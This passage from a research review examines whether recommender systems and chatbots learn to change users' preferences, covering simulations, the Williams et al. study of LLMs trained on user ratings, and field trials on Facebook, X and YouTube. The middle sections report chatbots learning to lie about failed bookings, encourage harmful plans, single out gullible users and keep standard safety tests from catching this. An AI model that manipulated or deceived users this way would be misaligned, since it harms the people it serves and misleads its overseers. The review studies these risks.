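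Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the feed with Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation and corrects the estimates by trial and error. The feed's only inputs were how many items it had shown from each source and how many of them the user had clicked. They did not include the users' click probabilities or the polarisation rule. The discount factor was 0.999, so later clicks counted almost in full. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning over the deep-learning version common in industry because the simple form provably converges on the best policy, while the deep version might have converged on a safe policy that was good but not the best.

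They then ran the trained feed 10,000 times with each kind of user. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing items, and their responses revealed which way they leaned. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing items, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it went back to left-wing items, which they now clicked much more often. It treated right-wing users the same way, with left and right swapped. Nothing in the simulation could polarise centrists, and the feed mostly showed them what they already liked. The pattern was the same for kinds of user that were not included in the feed's training.

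A rough calculation shows why this gets more clicks. Suppose each right-wing item raises a strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing items by a tenth. Showing her only left-wing items, with no polarisation, produces about 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Showing her seven right-wing items first produces less than one click but raises her rate on left-wing items from 40% to the 75% ceiling, so the remaining 23 left-wing items produce about 17. The total is about 18 clicks, or 50% more. If the feed could not change her, including the seven right-wing items would reduce the total, because she clicks on them only a tenth of the time.

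Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a cruder policy, which recommended the first ten items at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It earned similar rewards. They found this worrying because the algorithm learned to polarise users every time they retrained it, even though this safer policy was available. The similar rewards could also mean that deliberate polarisation earned little extra. But the crude policy polarised users too, because about three of its ten random items would have come from the opposing side.

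The simulation shows that an ordinary algorithm can learn to change people without being told that they can change. It cannot show that real people would respond the same way, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarisation into the simulation. They describe their environment as highly abstracted and suggest trying more sources, more complicated users and longer sessions.

### Chatbots trained on users' approval

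Developers usually train chatbots on ratings from paid annotators, but interest is growing in using the thumbs up and thumbs down that ordinary users give. These ratings cost nothing to collect and reflect whether customers are satisfied. Users also give them after reading the reply, which makes influence easier to reward. If Bob rated his first conspiracy theory only after it had converted him, he would give it +100 instead of −100. Carroll and colleagues point out that even a system with a horizon of one step would then be rewarded for converting him.

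Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a chatbot learns from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers retrained the chatbot to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, then let it talk to the simulated users again. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, but they started from about 128,000 different situations of four kinds:

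| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | She wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage her |
| Political questions | Her question reveals her opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |
| Booking assistance | The booking fails, but she cannot see that | Claim that it succeeded, or talk her out of the trip |
| Action advice | She is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that she is more likely to try it |

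Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings and became more extreme as training continued. The original model was almost entirely harmless, apart from some of its action advice and a tendency to agree with people about politics. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Only some of this is preference change. In therapy talk and the political questions, the chatbot mostly learned to go along with what the user already wanted or thought, which is a harmful form of adaptation. Telling her that a failed booking went through changes what she believes rather than what she wants. The clearest cases of changing what someone wants are the action advice and the attempts to talk her out of a trip, such as asking whether she really wants to go to New York in this weather. Even there, one or two exchanges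 are too few to show a lasting change. The experiment is better evidence that a chatbot will find whatever earns approval, including ways of influencing the user, than that it will gradually change her tastes.

In the first version of therapy talk, every simulated user rewarded the chatbot for encouraging her. This is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues made most users give good ratings only to sound advice. The rest, called "gameable", approved of harmful encouragement. The users' background descriptions implied that gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible.

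A personalised chatbot can exploit the 2% of users who reward harmful encouragement without losing any approval from the rest, as long as something in the conversation tells them apart. If it had to treat everyone alike, it would have no such incentive, because harmful encouragement would lose far more approval from the majority than it gained from the minority.

Targeting also makes the harm hard to detect. Williams and colleagues gave the trained models standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The models often scored no worse than before training, and when 2% of users were gameable, their scores didn't change. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy talk, even when the examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data. The researchers also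 had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in booking assistance the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking people out of their trips instead.

When Williams and colleagues had a chatbot trained on therapy conversations write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, and sometimes included plans to manipulate her for her own benefit. They are cautious about interpreting this because earlier work found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reaches its answers.

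A 2024 user study by Wen and colleagues also provides some evidence from real people. According to Williams and colleagues, training on human ratings had led language models to mislead their raters on factual and coding questions. The stakes were lower, and the study was about false beliefs, not preferences. But paid raters should be harder to exploit than users, because the model normally knows nothing about the person who will rate its reply.

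### Is the incentive strong enough to matter?

The main objection to these results is that they come from toy examples and simulated users. Carroll and colleagues chose Bob's scores, Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule, and Williams and colleagues decided which behaviour their simulated users would reward. Williams and colleagues themselves call their action-advice setting unrealistic, because users who take the harmful action in it go on to have a good experience and rate the chatbot more highly. An incentive that exists in such a model may be too weak to affect a real system, especially if the system can get more reward by finding out what people already like.

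The cooking and politics example shows how demanding the condition can be. To beat System A, a political feed has to raise the user's click rate on politics above the 60% that A already gets from her taste for cooking. If a feed with an even mix could raise it steadily from 20% to 80% over 1,000 items, it would get about 550 clicks to System A's 600. It would then get 70 clicks per hundred items to A's 60, and catch up after another 500 items, which a heavy user might see in a week. So the horizon is not much of an obstacle here, but it is doubtful whether any feed could change her that much.

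It should be easier to strengthen a taste that someone already has. The simulated news feed worked out which way a user leaned, strengthened that leaning and then catered to it, making left-wing users more left-wing. A system can therefore both match people's preferences and change them, which suggests that the claim that matching earns more is not a complete answer. Once a platform is good at matching, its incentive to change people depends on how much more it could earn by doing that as well.

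Noise makes small gains hard to find. By a common rule of thumb, an experimenter needs about 100 observations in each of two groups to reliably detect a rise in click rate from 40% to 60%, but nearly 4 million in each to detect a rise from 60% to 60.1%. The effects of influence are also delayed. If a user clicks on a political video in June, it is hard to tell which of the thousands of items she saw in May led her to click. Matching existing preferences is much easier to learn, since the click comes straight after the recommendation. The difficulty of learning to influence users probably protects those on small services more than those on the largest platforms, which have enough data to detect very small effects.

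Current training methods may also be poor at teaching systems to influence people over many steps. When Williams and colleagues lengthened the training horizon to as many as ten steps, they saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect long-term influence to become more effective as methods improve, which is plausible but untested. However, the chatbots learned to deceive and encourage people with a horizon of only one or two exchanges, so the study's main results do not depend on long horizons.

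Carroll and colleagues say it remains an open question whether current recommenders learn harmful ways of influencing people over the long term. The 2% result is a reason to look beyond averages, because a feed that had little effect on most people could still have learned to change the few who were easiest to influence.

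## Can a system with no such incentive still change its users?

A recommender that optimizes only for the next click has no incentive to change its users, in the narrower sense used by Kasirzadeh and Evans, which excludes side effects. It may still change them, because what it shows them affects what they like. At the next update, it learns from people whose tastes it has already altered.

### Preferences as directions

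Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's preferences and each item as arrows of length one. Each coordinate stands for something like a genre or a theme. How much the user likes an item is calculated by multiplying the two arrows coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. The total is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

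Let p be her preferences, q the item she sees and η a number for how easily she changes. After each item, her preferences become

p + η (p · q) q, rescaled to length one

where p · q is the match. If she likes the item, the match is positive and her preferences move towards it. If she dislikes it, they move away.

Suppose the first coordinate is taste for cooking, the second is taste for politics, and a user starts at (0.8, 0.6) with η = 0.5. The feed shows her a pure cooking video, (1, 0). The match is 0.8, so the rule adds 0.5 × 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0.4, 0), which gives (1.2, 0.6). Dividing by its length, 1.34, puts her at about (0.89, 0.45). A second cooking video takes her to (0.95, 0.32). Her taste for politics falls even though she has seen nothing political, because the rescaling makes each taste relative to the others.

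Now suppose the feed is myopic and has only this cooking video and a pure political one, (0, 1). At first her matches with them are 0.8 and 0.6, so it shows cooking. At the next step they are 0.89 and 0.45, and it shows cooking again. It would have made the same choices if she could not change, so it has no incentive to change her. But after ten videos her match with the political one has dropped from 0.6 to about 0.01.

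### Pleasing a user without knowing her

In this model a feed needs to know almost nothing about a user to please her. Dean and Morgenstern score a feed by its regret, the total amount by which its matches have fallen short of a perfect 1. They prove that if a feed keeps repeating any one item with a positive match, its regret never exceeds a fixed limit, however long it runs. With η = 0.5, an item that she barely likes soon does about as well as one that suits her:

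| Times she has seen the item | Match with an item that suits her | Match with an item she barely likes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Total regret, however long the feed runs | 0.4 | 4.7 |

Choosing the better item adds about 4.3 points in total, a trivial amount over thousands of recommendations. If the feed has no information about which items she likes, it can show one of two roughly opposite items for a while, keep showing it if her ratings are positive on balance, and otherwise switch to the other. Its regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of recommendations. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that under these dynamics, policies do well by learning very little about users and changing them instead.

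I would not read this as a description of a real feed, because an η of 0.5 means one video can noticeably change someone's preferences. With η = 0.001, going from 0.10 to 0.99 would take about 4,000 videos instead of ten. The model also leaves out boredom, though Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people tire quickly of very similar recommendations.

The same rule can drive similar people apart and bring different people together. Users at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) have nearly the same tastes, with a match of 0.96. If the feed always shows each of them the closer of the two videos, the first ends up caring only about cooking and the second only about politics. A third user, at (0.8, −0.6), likes cooking and dislikes politics. She has little in common with the first user, but both end up at (1, 0). Dean and Morgenstern call this local loss of variety "mode collapse". Everyone near an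 item converges on it, so users become less varied when the catalogue has fewer items than there are users.

### Mixing content to hold preferences still

To keep a user's preferences roughly where they began, Dean and Morgenstern then propose that a feed draw items at random from a mix whose pulls on her preferences balance out. Always showing her the closest item fails because, unless it matches her preferences exactly, it keeps pulling them towards itself.

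Suppose the catalogue also has a video about food policy at (0.28, 0.96), which is mostly politics with some cooking. The user at (0.8, 0.6) likes it exactly as much as the cooking video, but it lies on the opposite side of her. The cooking video moves her to (0.89, 0.45), and the food-policy video then brings her back to (0.79, 0.62). A feed that picks between the two with equal probability will keep her near her starting point on average.

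With more items, the feed shows item i with probability αᵢ, and the average effect depends on the matrix

Σ = α₁q₁q₁ᵀ + α₂q₂q₂ᵀ + … + α_N q_N q_Nᵀ

On average, each recommendation multiplies her preferences by I + ηΣ, where I is the identity matrix. Over time, her preferences turn towards the direction that this matrix stretches most, the dominant eigenvector of Σ. The algorithm picks the probabilities so that this direction matches her initial preferences. In the coin-toss example, Σ has an eigenvalue of 0.64 along (0.8, 0.6) and 0.36 at right angles to it, so her preferences tend to return to (0.8, 0.6). Dean and Morgenstern show that standard optimisation software can find suitable probabilities and make the gap between the two eigenvalues as large as possible.

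The algorithm needs the user's initial preferences, the direction of every item, and a varied catalogue. If the catalogue held only pure cooking and pure politics videos, an even mix would not pull her steadily in any direction, and any other mix would draw her to the more common topic. The proof also assumes that each recommendation affects her less than the one before. If her sensitivity stayed constant, every new video would keep pushing her preferences away from the target.

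Her initial preferences are hard to learn because each item the feed uses to learn about them also changes them. Dean and Morgenstern prove that exact ratings can in principle reveal where she started if the items cover every dimension of taste, but they leave noisy ratings to later work. Mistakes matter because the mix draws her to wherever the feed aims it. If the feed wrongly estimates that she started at (0.9, 0.44), it will move her to that point and keep her there.

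When the feed aims correctly, the total drift from her initial preferences grows only with the logarithm of the number of recommendations, but she enjoys the recommendations less. In the coin-toss example, her average match score stays near 0.8, whereas a steady stream of cooking videos would have brought it close to 1. Some of that higher score, however, would have come from changing her preferences.

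The mix would also undo changes that did not come from the feed, which is a harder problem. If she took up politics after joining a campaign, the mix would draw her back towards the tastes she had when she signed up for the feed, so the algorithm would still be influencing her preferences by keeping them from changing.

### What simulated feedback loops show

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) compared feeds that look ahead with feeds that do not. The paper calls a user's interests degenerate if they can move arbitrarily far from where they began. In its simulation, a user sees five items from a pool of 100 at each of 5,000 steps. For items that reinforce themselves, a click raises the user's interest and a skip lowers it.

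One recommender, the Oracle, has perfect information about the user's current interests and always shows her the five items she likes most. Another, the Optimal Oracle, shows the items whose appeal grows fastest, which brings the most clicks in the long run. The Optimal Oracle changed her interests fastest by far, followed by the Oracle, then two standard algorithms that learn from clicks while also trying less familiar items, and finally random recommendations. Under every recommender except the random one, both the feed and her strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items. Her interests therefore drifted even when the recommender didn't plan ahead, though planning made the drift faster.

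The Oracle's result also means that better predictions don't protect users from this drift. When Jiang and colleagues added a little randomness to the Oracle's rankings, the user's interests at first degenerated faster, because she came across items that hooked her more strongly. Larger amounts slowed the drift. The best remedy they found was to keep exploring while adding new items at a steady rate, so that no item has to be shown repeatedly, but even this did not stop the drift under either Oracle.

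The answer depends largely on whether tastes reinforce themselves. In a simpler version of the model, each showing multiplies a user's interest in an item by 1 + k. If k is 0.1, ten showings raise an interest of 1 to about 2.6. If k is −0.1, they reduce it to about 0.35, and it settles toward zero as the showings continue. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that interests are hidden and that studying this in practice would require a good way to measure them.

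A feedback loop can also change what people do without changing their preferences. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. Each user chooses an item based on how much she expects to like it and how high it is in the list, with second place counting for only 57% as much as first. She therefore chooses an item she expects to value at 0.5 in first place over one she expects to value at 0.8 in second. The recommender uses her choice to estimate her taste and ranks similar items highly next time.

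When Chaney and colleagues trained the recommenders once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike and then drifted apart again. When they retrained after every round, all the recommenders except the random one made users' choices more alike than ideal recommendations would have, without a matching increase in how much users enjoyed them. The users who lost the most enjoyment tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's. So if people on a platform start watching the same things, that does not by itself show that their preferences have converged.

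More recent simulations start from real records. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) used the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. It simulated two further years with eight recommenders, retraining each one monthly and varying how often people followed its suggestions. With three of the recommenders, Amazon customers' purchases overlapped more than twice as much when people always followed the suggestions as when they never did. On Last.fm, the largest increase in overlap was about 15%, and one recommender slightly reduced it.

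The group's previous paper, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), had reported that the loop made each person's purchases more varied. The 2026 paper traces that finding to the choice of comparison. At the end of the two years, people who followed more recommendations often had more varied consumption than people who followed fewer. But everyone's consumption narrowed over time. It narrowed even among simulated people who ignored the recommender completely, probably because the simulation had them choose largely from popular items and their own past favourites. In a before-and-after comparison, all of that narrowing would have looked like the recommender's effect. Like Chaney and colleagues, Barlacchi and colleagues measured what people consumed, not what they preferred.

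Other models make different assumptions about how people respond to recommendations, or include creators who respond too. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, assume that confirmation bias governs how people take in a recommendation. They find that sending everyone the same recommendation can leave the group in either of two stable states, and the result may not be what the sender intended. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) models creators who adapt their content to their audience and users who influence one another. In such a system, a feed could shift opinions by changing what creators make, even if its ranking rule stayed the same.

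None of these simulations can measure how strong the loop is in real life. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) divide the loop into three effects: what people engage with affects what the feed shows, what the feed shows affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with. The algorithm's design determines only the first. They found some evidence for each effect, though the effects were often small or dependent on context, and they found no study that had measured the whole loop with real users.

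If each effect is weak, the loop soon fades. Suppose a user raises the political share of her viewing by 10 points. The feed then shows her 5 points more politics, which raises her interest and adds another half point to her viewing. Each round adds a twentieth as much as the one before, so the total rise levels off at about 10.5 points. It would keep growing without leveling off only if each round added at least as much as the last.

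### Testing for incentives and testing for effects

A feed can change its users without having an incentive to, or have the incentive and not change them, so the incentive and the effect need separate tests. Testing for the incentive means working out how the feed would behave if its users could not change, while testing for the effect means observing what happens to them.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built small tests for incentives. In one, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now and gains it one point at the next step, so a learner that values only immediate reward should never cooperate. A simple myopic algorithm passed this test. But when they trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst performers with variants of the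 best, the copies often learned to cooperate. Q-learning, the method behind the simulated news feed in the previous section, failed in three of five runs even with its discount factor set to zero.

A one-step horizon therefore does not guarantee that a system behaves myopically. A platform that trains its feed on the next click but keeps whichever version has the best monthly figures may be selecting for long-term influence in much the same way.

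Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which seeing a topic at the top of the page always raises a user's interest in it. Users' interests drifted even when the recommender learned by an ordinary method of the kind that had passed the incentive tests. Selecting among copies made the drift faster and larger, so removing the selection would eliminate only the extra drift.

A randomised trial like the one described earlier would test for effects on users. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses the related problem of detecting when changes in a stream of data come from a model's own predictions. Such tests can detect a myopic feed that changes its users, but they can miss an incentive that the system has not yet learned to exploit. A feed that passes today could therefore fail after better training.

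Ordinary accuracy checks are not enough for either purpose. Once the myopic feed has turned its user into someone who cares only about cooking, it predicts her almost perfectly. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt call a model "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the data that people generate under it. Retraining leaves such a model unchanged, and the platform sees no sign that anything went wrong. Checking calibration is not enough either. A system is calibrated if, for example, users click on 60% of the items to which it gives a 60% chance of a click. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that when predictions shape outcomes, a perfectly calibrated predictor can still be a poor one.

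Passing an effect test may not be desirable. Krueger and colleagues would often rather remove a system's incentive to change people's preferences than give it an incentive to preserve them, since good arguments and new evidence also change people's minds. A feed that never changed anyone's mind would have to withhold those too.

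## What do experiments show about feeds and chatbots?

Researchers have tested feeds and chatbots on tens of thousands of people, usually by changing what a randomly chosen group sees and then surveying all participants. Most of these experiments are about politics. They measure opinions, such as whether the minimum wage should rise, and feelings, such as warmth towards the other party. These aren't quite preferences, because they also depend on what people believe.

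### Turning the algorithm down on Facebook and Instagram

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the common worry that social media polarise people by surrounding them with others who agree. They worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and had agreed that it could not block publication of the results. The trial had 23,377 users and ran for three months around the 2020 US presidential election. For a randomly chosen half of them, Facebook moved everything from friends, pages and groups on the user's own political side lower in the feed. On an average day, users with the ordinary feed saw 267 items, 143 of them from like-minded sources. Users with the altered feed saw 255 items, 92 of them from like-minded sources.

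Surveys after the election covered eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. None had measurably changed. Nyhan and colleagues measured effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people's answers vary. They could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight attitudes, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. A change of 0.12 SD would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

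Users with the altered feed engaged less with like-minded content in total, because they saw less of it, but they were more likely to react to each like-minded item they did see. If seeing such content gave people a taste for it, seeing a third less for three months should have weakened that taste. The higher reaction rate is only weak evidence against this explanation, because the items that remained in the feed may have been the most appealing.

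In a companion trial, Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. Users spent much less time on both platforms, according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary by IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University. They also saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Yet their political attitudes did not detectably change. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues set out to explain this result in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026).

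### Switching the algorithm on at X

Both Meta trials took away something users already had. If a ranked feed changes people mainly when they first start using it, removing it years later might have no detectable effect.

In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues recruited 4,965 active American users, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. About 1,200 had been using the chronological feed before the trial, and the rest the ranked one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of turning the algorithm on for the first group and off for the second.

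Turning the algorithm on moved people's opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Among people who switched to the ranked feed, 25% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Turning the algorithm off changed none of these opinions. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other (affective polarisation).

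The accounts that people followed help to explain the difference. At the end, about 12% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed a conservative account, compared with 8% of those who did not switch. Gauthier and colleagues found that a chronological feed, which shows only accounts the user follows, would have shown those who switched 60% more posts from conservative accounts than it showed people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off would therefore not have restored these users' old feeds. People who had been on the ranked feed for years had presumably made similar choices about which accounts to follow long before the trial.

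This explanation is persuasive but not certain, because people who used the chronological feed had to seek it out. They were older and better educated than the other users, and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues found that the results held after adjusting for such differences, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a wish to be in control.

The changed opinions are also hard to classify as preferences. The closest to a preference is the higher priority that people who switched to the ranked feed gave to policy issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Even that could reflect a new belief about how common crime is.

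### Removing hostile posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder X's ranked feed as people browsed, so they did not need the company's cooperation. A language model flagged political posts that expressed several kinds of hostility at once, such as contempt for the other party, support for undemocratic practices or opposition to working across party lines. In one experiment the extension moved these posts far down the feed, and in another it added more of them. Each experiment had its own control group.

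The 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the experiment each took part for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension altered their feeds only in the last seven. Afterwards they rated how warmly they felt towards people in the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees. Compared with their control groups, people who had seen fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.1 degrees higher, and people who had seen more gave ratings 2.5 degrees lower. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in American polarisation. The estimates are rough, and the first could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

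In short surveys inside the feed, anger and sadness also changed by about four or five points out of 100. These changes had disappeared by the final survey. The change in warmth ratings lasted at least until then, but the final survey took place only a day after the trial ended.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that looked like YouTube and used YouTube's real recommendations. They recruited 8,883 people across four experiments. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more. After each video, a balanced version of the site offered two videos from the same side as the last one and two from the other side. A slanted version offered three from the same side and one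 from the other. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average and answered surveys a week before the session and right after it.

The slant changed what people watched. The liberal share of the videos conservatives chose was 12 percentage points lower on the slanted site than on the balanced one. But the slanted site offered them fewer liberal videos, and Liu and colleagues calculate that people choosing at random would have shifted by about 12 points too. Liberals shifted by only 6 points. So the options on the screen can explain the change in viewing, which gives no sign of a change in taste.

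Participants' opinions hardly changed. Liu and colleagues scored them from 0 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative, and their experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. They found only two, both in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. In the fourth experiment, participants watched fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage. Sequences that grew steadily more extreme had no more effect than sequences that stayed the same, although moderates moved towards whichever side they were shown.

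Twenty-three minutes of exposure cannot show what years of YouTube would do, but it is long by the standards of the field. Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of similar experiments in the journal *PNAS* and found a median exposure of 101 seconds, which was often enough to change opinions. They also cite a longer trial with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges made people's news viewing more balanced without detectably changing their attitudes.

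### What users say they want

A different kind of study measures how well a feed serves the preferences people have now. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user, for each tweet, whether she wanted to see more like it.

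Users rated the tweets chosen by the algorithm slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 SD, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18 SD. The algorithm's tweets expressed much more anger, by 0.47 SD, and its political tweets made readers feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 SD. Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. It apparently got their attention partly by showing them political tweets that they said they would rather not see.

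Milli and colleagues surveyed people at one point in time, so their audit cannot show whether anyone's preferences changed. It does show that if Twitter's algorithm had been changing users' preferences to match its output, it had not made them say they wanted the political tweets it chose. Such answers might not reveal a habit of clicking on angry tweets.

A feed that adapted better to what people say they want might do more to confirm the views they already hold. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by stated preference, picking each user's ten favourites from the roughly twenty tweets, the result was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed at about the same level.

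### Chatbots told to persuade

Chatbots have produced much larger changes than feeds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages about it with an AI or a human persuader. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

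| Persuader | Rise in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the policies themselves, spent about eight hours preparing, and earned more the more they persuaded. In a second experiment, the coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Among people who had opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

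Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. In another approach, described in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers gave chatbots randomly chosen instructions, counted the claims each instruction produced, and compared the counts with how far people's attitudes moved. Random assignment made the audiences alike, but an instruction that produces more claims may also change the tone or the choice of argument.

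If the chatbots persuaded people mainly with factual claims, they may have changed what people believed about a policy more than what they valued. Those claims were not necessarily true. The AI also influenced behaviour in the last experiment, where it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

The chatbot's 13-point effect can't be compared directly with the feed's 2-degree effect. The chatbot argued for one policy and people gave their answers immediately, whereas a feed shows hundreds of posts on many subjects. The researchers had also told the chatbots to persuade, using a strategy that had worked best in earlier research. The results show that chatbots can change people's political views when instructed to, but not that a chatbot trained to please its users would do so. The nearest evidence on that question is still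 the work with simulated users.

### Why the results differ

The feed trials seem to disagree, but they changed different things for different lengths of time.

| Trial | Length | Change to the feed | Effect on opinions or feelings | Effect on engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | 3 months | A third less like-minded content | None measurable | No significant change in time spent |
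| Guess and colleagues | Up to 3 months | Ranking off | None detectable | Less time spent |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 7 weeks | Ranking on | Opinions 0.12 SD more conservative | Up 0.14 SD |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 7 weeks | Ranking off | None detectable | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 7 days | Fewer or more hostile posts | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party | No significant change |
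| Liu and colleagues | 23 minutes | Slanted recommendations | Almost none | Watch time up in one group, down in another |

The amount of relevant content that each trial changed explains the pattern better than length alone. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect after a week, while Nyhan and colleagues found none after three months. The posts that Piccardi and colleagues flagged made up about a tenth of their participants' feeds, and the extension removed nearly all of them from view. Nyhan and colleagues cut like-minded content on Facebook, which reduced uncivil posts only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw. The two teams defined hostility differently, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. Politics also made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, compared with roughly half of the posts in the X feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected.

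Past exposure may also explain some of the null results. Nyhan and colleagues accept that their trial could not detect any effects Facebook had on its users before 2020, and that seeing more like-minded content might polarise people even if seeing less does not make them less polarised. They found no sign that the effects varied with how long people had been on Facebook. That counts somewhat against the idea that the early months matter most, though a user who had joined two years before the trial was already past those months.

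Some outcomes are also easier to change than others. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers on the X study works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift within weeks while political identities take much longer. This fits the results on Trump and Ukraine, but it fits less well with Piccardi and colleagues' finding that feelings about the other party changed within a week. The difference could be explained if those feelings respond mainly to hostile posts and X's algorithm did not add enough of them.

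All of these trials compare individuals, so they miss any effect that reaches both groups. Milli and colleagues point out that a ranking algorithm can change what people post. Suppose that politicians write angrier posts because X's algorithm rewards them, and that this makes every user 5 degrees colder towards the other party. People with chronological feeds follow the same politicians, so they become colder too. If the ranked feed also puts the angriest posts at the top and makes its users one degree colder still, a trial will show an effect of 1 degree when the total is 6. A researcher would have to compare whole communities or countries to find the other 5.

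Averages can hide large effects on a few people. If a feed moved 2% of its users by a full standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, the average would change by 0.02 SD, well within the range that Nyhan and colleagues could not rule out. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the US at the time, so 2% would be more than 4 million people. Nyhan and colleagues looked for such groups and found nothing significant in 272 estimates, but they could only look for groups defined by things they had measured. On X, the change in opinion seems to have come almost entirely from Republicans and Independents, though Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to be sure.

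If the effect that Piccardi and colleagues found kept building up by 2 degrees a week, someone who began at zero would reach the top of the warmth scale in under a year. The effect must therefore level off or fade at some point, but a short trial cannot show when.

### Does changing users pay?

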